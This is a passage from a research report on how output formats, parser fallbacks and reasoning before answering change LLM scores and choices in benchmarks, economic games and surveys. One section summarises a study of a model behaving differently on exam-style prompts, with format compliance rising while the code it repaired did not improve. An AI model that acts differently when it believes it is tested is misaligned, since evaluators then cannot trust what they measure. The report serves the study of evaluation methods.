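GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the output limit and no responses cut off, so running out of space was not the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% under every condition. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan concludes that a format reduces accuracy when the task is already close to the limit of what a model can do. But Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same free-text score on the difficult problems, so that score alone does not predict which model will lose accuracy.

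Forced function calling, which requires the model to respond by filling in the inputs of a program, lowered scores the most in Fan's experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text but 10% with forced function calling, because it filled in the inputs without writing any reasoning first. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it usually did not, and scored 57%.

Researchers still disagree about how enforcing a format affects accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to Lee and colleagues. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three open-weight models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B and 25.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared enforced and unenforced output using the same prompt and expected format, and found that accuracy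 was as high or higher with enforcement. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Last Letter rose from 69.4% to 72.4%.

The disagreement may depend partly on whether the software also controls the reasoning. In the Qwen3-8B comparison, the model reasoned freely first, and the software enforced the format only on the final answer. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning as well, its responses shrank to less than half their length, some contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been, and its maths score fell by 59 points.

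On reasoning tasks, a format is most likely to lower a score when it is elaborate or leaves no room to reason, and it is more likely to lower the scores of weaker models than stronger ones. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Enforcement when there is no right answer

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcement cannot make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay the same. Their proof does not carry over to a cooperation rate. Let *r* be the reasoning already written and *a* an answer in the allowed format. With enforcement, the probability of *a* becomes

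P(*a* | *x*, *r*) / *Z*(*a*)

At each token of *a*, the model gives a total probability to the tokens that the software allows. *Z*(*a*) is the product of these totals, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it never lowers the probability of *a*. For a maths problem with one correct answer, enforcement therefore can't make that answer less likely if the software allows it. In a game, both actions are allowed, and enforcement can raise the probability of one more than the other.

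Suppose the answer must be "cooperate" or "defect". The model begins with "co" 30% of the time and always completes it as "cooperate". It begins with "de" the other 70% of the time. Without enforcement of the format, it completes this as "defect" in 30% of all responses and as "depends" in 40%. The parser cannot read "depends", so the readable responses are split evenly between "cooperate" and "defect".

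With enforcement, the software lets both beginnings through, because each could lead to a valid answer. It blocks "depends" only after the model has written "de", which leaves "defect" as the one valid answer. The test now records 70% defection. Every response is readable, but many of the recorded defections come from cases where the model would otherwise have avoided choosing.

### Scoring the form and the content separately

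A valid format is weak evidence that the content is right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the two separately. All 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the same problem in small models as "wrong answer, valid schema". A schema lists the fields and types that a JSON response must follow.

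A model can also break the required format while making the same decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, using four wordings of the prompt with the same requirements. With one rewording, the share of responses that contained valid JSON fell from 98.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.7% to 14.8% for Llama 3 8B. Yet both models mostly chose the same category as before, with agreement often above 90%. This was measurable because they looked for the category even in broken JSON, whereas a stricter parser would have lost most of these decisions.

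In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) studied how OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B responds to prompts that sound like an exam. In one task, the model had to repair a short piece of faulty code and return only the repaired version inside a marked block. The wrapping and the code were scored separately. At high reasoning effort, the exam-style prompt raised the share of responses with correct wrapping by 26 percentage points over a prompt in everyday language, but the share that passed a check on the code itself did not change. Scoring only the wrapping would have made code repair appear to improve. Each condition had only 19 items, so the 26-point increase represents five items.

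Ahmed and colleagues' arithmetic results are harder to interpret because the exam-style prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the everyday prompt asked for the answer alone. With the exam-style prompt, the share of responses containing only the answer was 42 points lower at medium effort and 40 points lower at high effort, while accuracy was 2 and 12 points higher. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the change in style to the model's awareness of being evaluated, but the model may just have followed each prompt's instructions. Separating the two explanations would require an exam-style prompt that asks for only the answer and an everyday prompt that asks for steps.

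The scoring rule mattered even more when the model was asked to cite sources. One prompt required exactly three DOIs, the identifiers of published papers, and the model supplied three in 35% of responses at medium effort and 25% at high effort. The other prompt also allowed the model to say it was uncertain and give none. The model scored 100% under that rule, but nearly three quarters of its responses contained no citations.

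### Answer formats in games and negotiation

Few studies directly test the effect of format in strategic settings. The closest is *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which compared open answers with multiple choice in four models. In the first part, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, or between itself and another person, in 25 rounds with different exchange rates. It either named any amounts or picked from 21 options in steps of 5 points.

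The researchers used the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure consistency. A score of 1 means that some fixed set of preferences could explain all 25 choices, and lower scores mean that the choices contradict each other more seriously.

| Model | Risk task, open answer | Risk task, multiple choice | Sharing task, open answer | Sharing task, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
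| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.916 |

Multiple choice lowered consistency in the two small models and had no significant effect on it in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. But a format can change what a model chooses without making its choices less consistent. In the second part of the study, Wang and colleagues gave the same models five decisions from four games: how much to give away, how much to offer another player, the smallest offer to accept, how much to contribute to a public good, and how much risk to take. Multiple choice significantly changed the average decision in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

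Some of these changes may come from options missing from the list. When GPT-4o could name any amount, it set its smallest acceptable offer at $1 in all 100 runs. The multiple-choice list went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not choose $1. The list included every whole number in the range only in the public goods game. A closed list of actions can therefore force a model to decide differently even when the parser reads every answer correctly.

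Set formats are useful in negotiation research because, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains, it is often unclear in free text whether a price is a binding offer. If a seller writes "I was hoping for about 50", a program has no reliable way to determine whether the buyer can accept that price. A separate field for offers removes the ambiguity.

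Existing comparisons usually change more than the format. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares bargaining with and without written messages alongside the numerical offers. Removing the messages lowered the share of talks that ended in agreement from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible joint gain that the parties achieved from 95.4% to 92.8%. These differences are small, and they combine the effects of having less to read and having less to write. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also removed the conversation in an experiment where agents could exchange only numbers. Every model acting as a buyer then opened at $225,000, the lowest price in the range acceptable to both sides.

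In game experiments, the output format often changes together with the reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which studies cooperation, required JSON only in the condition where models wrote out reasoning of a set length. The other conditions used plain text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of JSON.

### How a fallback action biases a cooperation rate

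When the parser cannot read a move, the software still has to record something. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, if a model's JSON leaves out a term of the deal, the software fills it in from a previous offer. This keeps the negotiation going, but the record then contains a term the model did not state in that turn.

In a cooperation game, the fallback action recorded for unreadable responses can make reasoning appear to change a model's decisions when it doesn't. For example, a model might cooperate in 60 of 100 runs whether or not it reasons first. In the answer-only condition, it writes one letter, the parser reads every response, and the test records 60% cooperation. In the reasoning-first condition, it must end with a JSON object, but 20 runs reach the output limit before completing one. Of the 80 readable runs, 48 cooperate. The test therefore records 48% cooperation if the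 fallback is defection, an apparent drop of 12 points, and 68% if the fallback is cooperation, an apparent rise of 8 points.

More generally, if the parser cannot read a share *u* of the runs and the readable ones cooperate at rate *p*, the test records

(1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* × *f*

where *f* is 1 if the fallback action is cooperation and 0 if it is defection. The bias grows with *u*, so even a fallback rule that applies equally to both conditions will distort the comparison if one condition produces more unreadable responses.

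Leaving out the unreadable runs gives the right answer in this example, 48 out of 80 or 60%, but only because the model was equally likely to cooperate in readable and unreadable runs. Suppose instead that it writes more when it considers what both players could gain, so that 18 of the 20 runs cut off would have ended in cooperation. Then only 42 of the 80 readable runs end in cooperation, or 52.5%. Collecting new runs until there are 100 readable ones has the same problem, because the new runs are cut off in the same way.

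Many researchers leave out unreadable answers without reporting how many there were. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments of this kind and found that only four gave the proportion of unreadable answers.

A researcher can repair some responses by asking a second model to put them into the right format, as Tam and colleagues did. This works well if the decision is already in the text. If the response stopped before the first model decided, the second model may supply its own decision. Andric checked the parser in the negotiation experiment for errors.

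### Recounting unreadable answers against the claim

Worst-case recoding shows whether unreadable responses could explain a result. The researcher counts each unreadable response in the direction least favourable to the claim and checks whether the claim still holds. In the example above, if the claim is that reasoning lowers cooperation, all 20 unreadable runs in the reasoning-first condition are counted as cooperation. This gives a cooperation rate of 68%, compared with 60% in the answer-only condition, so the data do not support the claim.

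The next invented experiment has a larger effect and fewer unreadable responses, with 100 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Cooperate | Defect | Unreadable | Cooperation among readable runs | Cooperation after worst-case recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 62 | 36 | 2 | 63.3% | 62% |
| Reasoning-first | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44.4% | 50% |

The researcher counts the two unreadable answer-only runs as defections and the ten unreadable reasoning-first runs as cooperation, which gives the smallest possible gap between the two formats. The gap shrinks from 18.8 points to 12, but cooperation is still lower with reasoning.

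Chance is a separate source of uncertainty. Applying the standard error formula from the previous section to the recoded rates gives a 95% confidence interval from −25.7 to +1.7 points, which includes zero. If 400 runs per condition produced the same percentages, the interval would run from −18.8 to −5.2 points. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the range left open by unreadable responses narrows only if the share of those responses falls.

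When few responses are excluded, the range of possible rates for all responses is narrow. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) limited GPT-4o's answers to 20 characters and excluded the 3.2% of responses that broke the required format, for example by starting to reason. If 3.2% of the responses in a game were excluded and 90% of the rest were cooperative, the cooperation rate for all responses would be between 87.1%, if none of the excluded responses were cooperative, and 90.3%, if all of them were.

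Worst-case recoding needs more care in repeated games and negotiations, because the other party responds to the fallback action. If the software plays "defect" in round three after a parser error, an opponent that retaliates will defect in round four, and the model may then defect in return. Changing the record of round three to "cooperate" does not undo these later defections. The researcher has to treat every round from the fallback action onward as unreadable and assign it the least favourable outcome.

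## Does reasoning first make a single strategic choice less arbitrary?

A model's choice is arbitrary to the extent that it depends on details unrelated to the payoffs, such as the letter that stands for an action or the action's place in a list. Working through the payoffs before choosing should reduce the influence of these details. Foster's experiments, which vary the payoffs separately from the letters and the order, show that it does in some situations. In others, the model concludes that the actions are tied and then almost always picks the one listed first.

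### A game with no safe fixed choice

The game is asymmetric matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. In the table, *u* is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and *k* is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row earns *ku*, Column earns *u* | Row earns *u*, Column earns 2*u* |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row earns *u*, Column earns 2*u* | Row earns 2*u*, Column earns *u* |

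If Column can predict Row's choice, Column can always earn 2*u*, so Row needs to be unpredictable. Column needs to be unpredictable for the same reason. Game theorists call choosing at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. In this game, that means each player's probabilities must give the other player the same expected payoff from each action.

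Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column's average earnings are then

Left: *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × 2*u* = (2 − *p*)*u*

Right: *p* × 2*u* + (1 − *p*) × *u* = (1 + *p*)*u*

These are equal when *p* = 1/2. If Row played Top more often, Column would always choose Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability *q*. Row's average earnings are

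Top: *q* × *ku* + (1 − *q*) × *u* = (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)*u*

Bottom: *q* × *u* + (1 − *q*) × 2*u* = (2 − *q*)*u*

These are equal when *kq* = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*.

When *k* rises from 2 to 8, Row's largest prize quadruples, but Row should still play Top half the time. Column should cut Left from 50% to 12.5%, even though Column's own prizes stay the same. But in an earlier laboratory experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top when the prize was large. Top is a sensible choice for someone who expects Column to pick each side equally often, because at *k* = 8 it would then earn 4.5*u* on average, compared with 1.5*u* for Bottom.

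Foster's prompt told the model that it was matched with "another participant" for a one-time decision. The prompt listed the earnings for all four outcomes and did not mention equilibrium or randomness. The 12 counterbalanced variants used the letter pairs J and F, K and Q, and W and Z. For each role and value of *k*, each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies per variant at each base prize, or 1,440 in total. The commercial models gave 10 per variant at each base prize, or 360.

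### What reasoning changed in the game

The table shows the percentage of replies choosing Top or Left from the three open-weight models, which ran both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Condition | Row: Top, *k* = 4 | Row: Top, *k* = 8 | Column: Left, *k* = 4 | Column: Left, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | | *50* | *50* | *25* | *12.5* |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Answer-only | 65.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 52.4 |
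| Qwen3.8 27B | Reasoning-first | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Answer-only | 55.8 | 97.2 | 32.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Reasoning-first | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Answer-only | 54.2 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Reasoning-first | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

With reasoning, every model responded strongly to its own prize when playing as Row. Foster measured this response as the slope of the probability of Top against the natural logarithm of *k*, which should be zero in equilibrium. With reasoning, the slopes ranged from 0.33 to 0.36 across all six models, including the commercial Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a slope of 0.35, raising *k* from 2 to 8 makes Top about 49 percentage points more likely, enough to move a model from choosing Top half the time to choosing it almost always. Without reasoning,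 Gemma 4's slope was 0.34, while those of Qwen3.8 (0.12) and Nemotron (0.03) were not clearly different from zero.

Reasoning therefore moved Qwen3.8 and Nemotron further from equilibrium when they played as Row. But their answer-only choices were near 50% partly for reasons unrelated to the game. The next table shows how often each model chose the first-listed action, and how often it chose one letter over the other in each pair. A model unaffected by order or letters would score 50% on every measure.

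| Model | Condition | First-listed action | J over F | K over Q | W over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Answer-only | 58.7 | 35.5 | 64.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Reasoning-first | 60.9 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Answer-only | 78.4 | 54.1 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Reasoning-first | 65.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Answer-only | 49.9 | 49.7 | 56.2 | 25.9 |
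| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Reasoning-first | 81.9 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 47.5 |

Reasoning nearly removed the letter effects. Nemotron, for example, chose Z over W about three quarters of the time when it answered immediately, but only slightly more than half the time after reasoning. Reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect of order, which shrank in Gemma 4, hardly changed in Qwen3.8, and went from nothing to 82% in Nemotron.

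These averages combine situations where reasoning had opposite effects. When the payoffs favoured one action, order mattered little after reasoning. At *k* = 8 and a base prize of $100, Qwen3.8 playing as Row chose Top between 35% and 95% of the time across the 12 variants when it answered at once, and between 97.5% and 100% of the time when it reasoned first.

At *k* = 2, the game is symmetric and neither action is better if the opponent plays evenly. The models that reasoned as Row almost always took the first-listed action: Gemma 4 in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and the commercial models in 348 to 355 of 360. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 had done much the same, but Qwen3.8 had chosen the first-listed action in only about 87% of its answers at the $100 prize.

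Nemotron behaved this way as Column at every value of *k*, choosing the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies after reasoning. This is probably because Column earns 1.5*u* from either action if Row chooses each action half the time, however large Row's prize is. Under that assumption, Column's actions are tied in all three versions. About 90% of Nemotron's reasoning texts as Column at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8 contained "arbitrary" or a closely related word, although a word search cannot show how the model used the idea.

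### An even split made of fixed choices

Reporting only the pooled percentages would have hidden most of this. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row, with *k* = 4 and a $100 prize, all 480 replies followed the listing order, yet the pooled share of Top was exactly 50%, the equilibrium prediction.

At *k* = 2, the pooled share is uninformative for another reason. Because the game is symmetric, labelling Top as J and listing it first produces the same prompt as labelling Bottom as J and listing it first. The same answer therefore counts as Top in one variant and Bottom in the other, so the pooled share must be about 50% even for a model that always picks J or always picks the first action.

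A better test compares separate replies to the same prompt. If each reply independently had a 50% chance of being Top, two replies would agree half the time. With reasoning, pairs of replies to the same *k* = 2 prompt for Row agreed in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The reasoning texts help explain why the models settled on one action. Foster read 68 of them from the versions with *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. All 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 contain the correct equilibrium probabilities, followed by an argument for a single action. One Gemma 4 text describes equilibrium play as flipping a coin, then continues, "But since I have to pick one". Many texts written as Column favoured Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, and this reasoning leads to Right in every run even when that probability is 75%.

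Gemini 3.8 Flash made inconsistent predictions in the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column it chose Right, predicting that Row would try for the large prize. It also named Goeree or Holt in 13% of its replies at the $100 prize, so it recognised the experiment at least some of the time.

When the model reasoned first, its arguments converged across runs and its closing sentence followed from them. In 65 of the 72 prompts that put Gemma 4 in Row's position at *k* = 4 or *k* = 8, all 40 replies chose Top. In principle, a model that reasons first could still mix its choices, either because different runs produce different arguments or because the same argument leaves the final letter uncertain.

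The answer format changed along with the reasoning. The letter appeared in a closing sentence instead of at the start of the reply, so it followed different text, which could explain some of the decline in letter effects. The format change is a less convincing explanation for the response to the prize, because the reasoning texts explicitly give the argument for Top.

### Following a stated probability

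A model might fail to mix because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it cannot carry out the right ones. To separate these two causes, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the model to choose one named letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100. The error is the average gap, across all nine, between the stated probability and the share of times the model chose that letter.

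Qwen3.8 did moderately well when it answered at once. It chose the named letter in about 31% of replies when the stated probability was one third, and in about 21% when it was one quarter. When it reasoned first, it chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities, and its mean error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points. A model that always picks the more likely letter, and splits evenly when the probability is one half, has a mean error of 15.4 points. Qwen3.8's error was higher because it picked the named letter 77% of the time at one half.

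The error also depends on the sampling temperature. A lower temperature makes the software favour the most probable tokens more strongly. Qwen3.8's immediate answers had an error of 9.1 points at a temperature of 1 and 17.6 points at 0.25, almost as large as with reasoning.

Reasoning did not increase the error for Gemma 4 or Nemotron. Gemma 4's error was about 18 points with or without reasoning, because it always chose the more likely letter. Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7 points with reasoning. When it answered immediately, it favoured the named letter regardless of the instruction, choosing it in 56% of replies even when the stated probability was 1%. After reasoning, it made a more orderly error, always choosing the more likely letter.

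The models often wrote about randomness without producing it. A word search found apparent results of imagined draws, such as a coin landing on one side, in 64.5% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts. Yet none of its 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities ended in the less likely letter, though following those probabilities exactly would have produced about 666 that did.

Giving models a record of their previous choices did not solve the problem either. As with the counterbalanced variants, the overall split was about right, but each choice was easy to predict. At a probability of 1/2, five of the six models brought their share of the named letter to between 49% and 55% by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter.

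An external source of randomness worked much better. Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the stated-probability task, the models used the tool for nearly every decision, and mean errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, close to what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

In the game, the tool's benefit depended on whether the model chose to draw a number. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew one in almost every decision, and its Row slope fell from 0.33 to 0.02. Gemma 4 rarely drew one when the prize was large, and its slope stayed at 0.35. But at *k* = 2, where reasoning had led every model to the first-listed action, all six used the tool, and their choices as Row became almost evenly split within each prompt. The models therefore seem to have settled on the first-listed action because they lacked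 a way to break a tie.

An opponent can exploit predictable choices in this game. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then tested that action on the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium. With the tool, the gain was at most 14%, and it was not distinguishable from zero for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

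### Position bias in choices between investments

The link between order effects and near-ties also appears outside games. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with one letter, A or B. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time, so a model whose choice depended only on the portfolios would change its letter.

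When two portfolios swapped positions, seven open-weight models always changed their letter if one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. Position determined 14% of the choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the portfolios were about equally attractive. A bias can therefore be present in a model's probabilities but not show in its choices until the options are close in value.

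In an additional test, four of these models explained their reasoning before choosing. Buchanan and Foster describe the choice with an equation for the log-odds of A, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

log-odds of A = α + κ × (value of A − value of B)

Here α is the position bias and κ is the model's sensitivity to value, where value is the return in percentage points after a deduction for risk. The table gives α as the chance of choosing A when both portfolios have the same value.

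| Model | Chance of A at equal value, answer-only | Chance of A at equal value, reasoning-first | κ, answer-only | κ, reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Reasoning increased both the position bias and the sensitivity to value, so its net effect depends on how much the options differ in value. Suppose B is worth 25 points more than A, a very large gap in this experiment. By the equation, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly picks A 31% of the time when it answers at once and 13% when it reasons. If B is worth only 5 points more, it wrongly picks A 49% of the time when it answers at once and 85% when it reasons. Gemma 2 shows less of this trade-off because its bias roughly tripled in log-odds while its sensitivity barely changed.

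Qwen3's apparent reversal from favouring A to favouring B is less certain. With a different selection of portfolio pairs, its immediate answers already favoured B. Also, the design always lists A first, so α combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the position. However, Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used other labels.

The position a model favours also varies between tasks. In immediate answers, Gemma 4 leaned towards the second-listed portfolio but the first-listed action in matching pennies. A correction estimated in one experiment could therefore make the bias worse in another.

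### How much of a changed choice is sampling noise?

A model can answer the same prompt differently by chance, so a difference between a direct choice and one made after reasoning does not by itself show that reasoning had an effect. A useful comparison is a condition in which the model chooses first and explains afterwards, which is in effect still a direct choice.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, included this condition in a simulated survey about affordable housing. They gave three open-weight models profiles of US residents that included a political party and a housing situation, and asked about a development either an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The four questions, on support and voting, used a four-point scale. Across 90 matched sets of prompts, they gave 360 comparisons with a direct choice for each model.

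| Model | Differs from direct choice when explanation comes after | Differs from direct choice when explanation comes first | Average change in score when explanation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.356 |

Sampling noise can explain only a small part of the changes for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. These models nearly always repeated their direct choice when they explained it afterwards. Explaining first also lowered their average support, which would have stayed about the same if answering directly and explaining first produced answers with the same probabilities.

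By contrast, Phi-4's choices changed about 21% of the time when the explanation came afterwards. That is how often two answers would differ if a model gave one of two options 88% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21%). Explaining first added only about 9 points, and the changes went in both directions almost equally, with 15.3% of choices becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive.

Subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough estimate of the effect, because the request for a later explanation is part of the prompt and may alter the choice. Comparing two direct runs of the same prompt would measure the noise more cleanly, and comparing two explanation-first runs would show whether explaining first makes choices more or less repeatable.

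The survey also has no right answer, so a changed choice is not necessarily less arbitrary. Cai and colleagues found that explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 points for Qwen 2.5, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's choices changed the most even though its mentions of distance rose the least, so the increase in mentions does not explain the changed choices in any simple way.

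### When calculation settles the choice

Reasoning seems to help more clearly when one option has a higher average payoff. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles and compared their choices with those of a player who always takes the higher average payoff. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made choices close to this player's and gave nearly the same answers when the gambles changed places or when gains became losses. Both changes strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1.

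These two groups differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering. The researchers also varied the request for an explanation within each model, and the results were less consistent. Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most conversational models closer to the player who maximises average payoff, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further away with either request. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

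Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it, so some of these effects may come from the request for an explanation alone. They also capped replies at 1,024 tokens and excluded replies without a valid choice, which could bias the comparison if long mathematical explanations reached the cap more often.

Reasoning may reduce order effects mainly by identifying a better option, which would explain the contrast with matching pennies. A correct calculation identifies a better option in the gambles but ends in a tie in the symmetric version of matching pennies, where models then follow the order of the list more consistently than they did without reasoning. The portfolio results show that reasoning can fail to reduce order effects in small models even when the options differ in value, because their position bias may grow faster than their sensitivity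 to value.

An experimenter who lists the options in only one order could mistake this tie-breaking for a strategic effect of reasoning. With *k* = 2 and a $100 prize, when Top was listed first, Nemotron as Row chose it in 56% of immediate answers and 100% of replies after reasoning. When Top was listed second, the rate fell from 47% in immediate answers to less than 1% after reasoning.

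## Does reasoning make models cooperate less?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, a player always earns more by defecting. If reasoning helps a model find the higher-paying option, as it often did with the gambles in the previous section, it should therefore lower cooperation, and several experiments have found that it does. But the effect is much smaller in some comparisons than in others, and it can disappear or reverse when the game repeats or when the prompt gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

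### Experiments in which cooperation fell

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado told GPT-4o that it was one of four players with 100 points each. It could contribute all its points to a common pot that would double (Option A) or keep them (Option B). This gave the game the same payoff structure as the four-player example at the start of the report. The model decided once, with no real opponents.

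GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it first had to write out a set number of reasoning steps, requiring five or six was enough to lower cooperation sharply, and cooperation did not recover with more. With 15 steps the rate was 33%, which by the formula given earlier is a fall of 63 points from the direct-answer rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 53 to 73. In another condition, GPT-4o answered directly and then received a second message: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut its cooperation rate by 57.7%.

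The researchers then compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials for each model and game. They added the dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and cannot respond. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model without built-in reasoning and the second is for the model with it.

| Models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
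|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

All 12 comparisons go in the same direction. To test the effect on groups, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to be a group's gain over what it would have had if every player had kept their points, since four players who always contribute gain 400 points a round, or 4,000 in all. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of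 o1 earned less in total.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. In every round, they could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the study defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. The figures for o1-preview were 9.2 tokens and 51%.

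### Other explanations for the fall

Li and Shirado set only the number of reasoning steps, and GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. They report one five-step chain that preceded a decision. Its steps are to clarify the objective, analyse the consequences of cooperating, analyse those of defecting, compare the two, and finally consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. If the researchers had written that last step, they would have been telling the model to defect.

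The example still complicates the claim that reasoning lowers cooperation because it reveals the consequences of each choice. The prompt described the game but gave the model no goal. In this chain of thought, GPT-4o added the goal of serving its own interest, and comparing the payoffs favours defection only under a goal of that kind. One published example is not enough to establish how often this happened.

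The JSON format used with the reasoning steps is another possible cause. The researchers also repeated the request whenever the model wrote the wrong number of steps, which could have favoured some kinds of reasoning over others. Cooperation also fell in the reflection condition, which avoided both problems because it used plain text and no fixed number of steps.

Reflection also has a weakness, because GPT-4o's first answer was almost always to contribute. If a request to reconsider simply makes a model change its answer some of the time, those changes will almost always reduce cooperation. Researchers could check this by sending the same request to DeepSeek-V3, which cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. If the request only causes switching, DeepSeek-V3 should become more cooperative.

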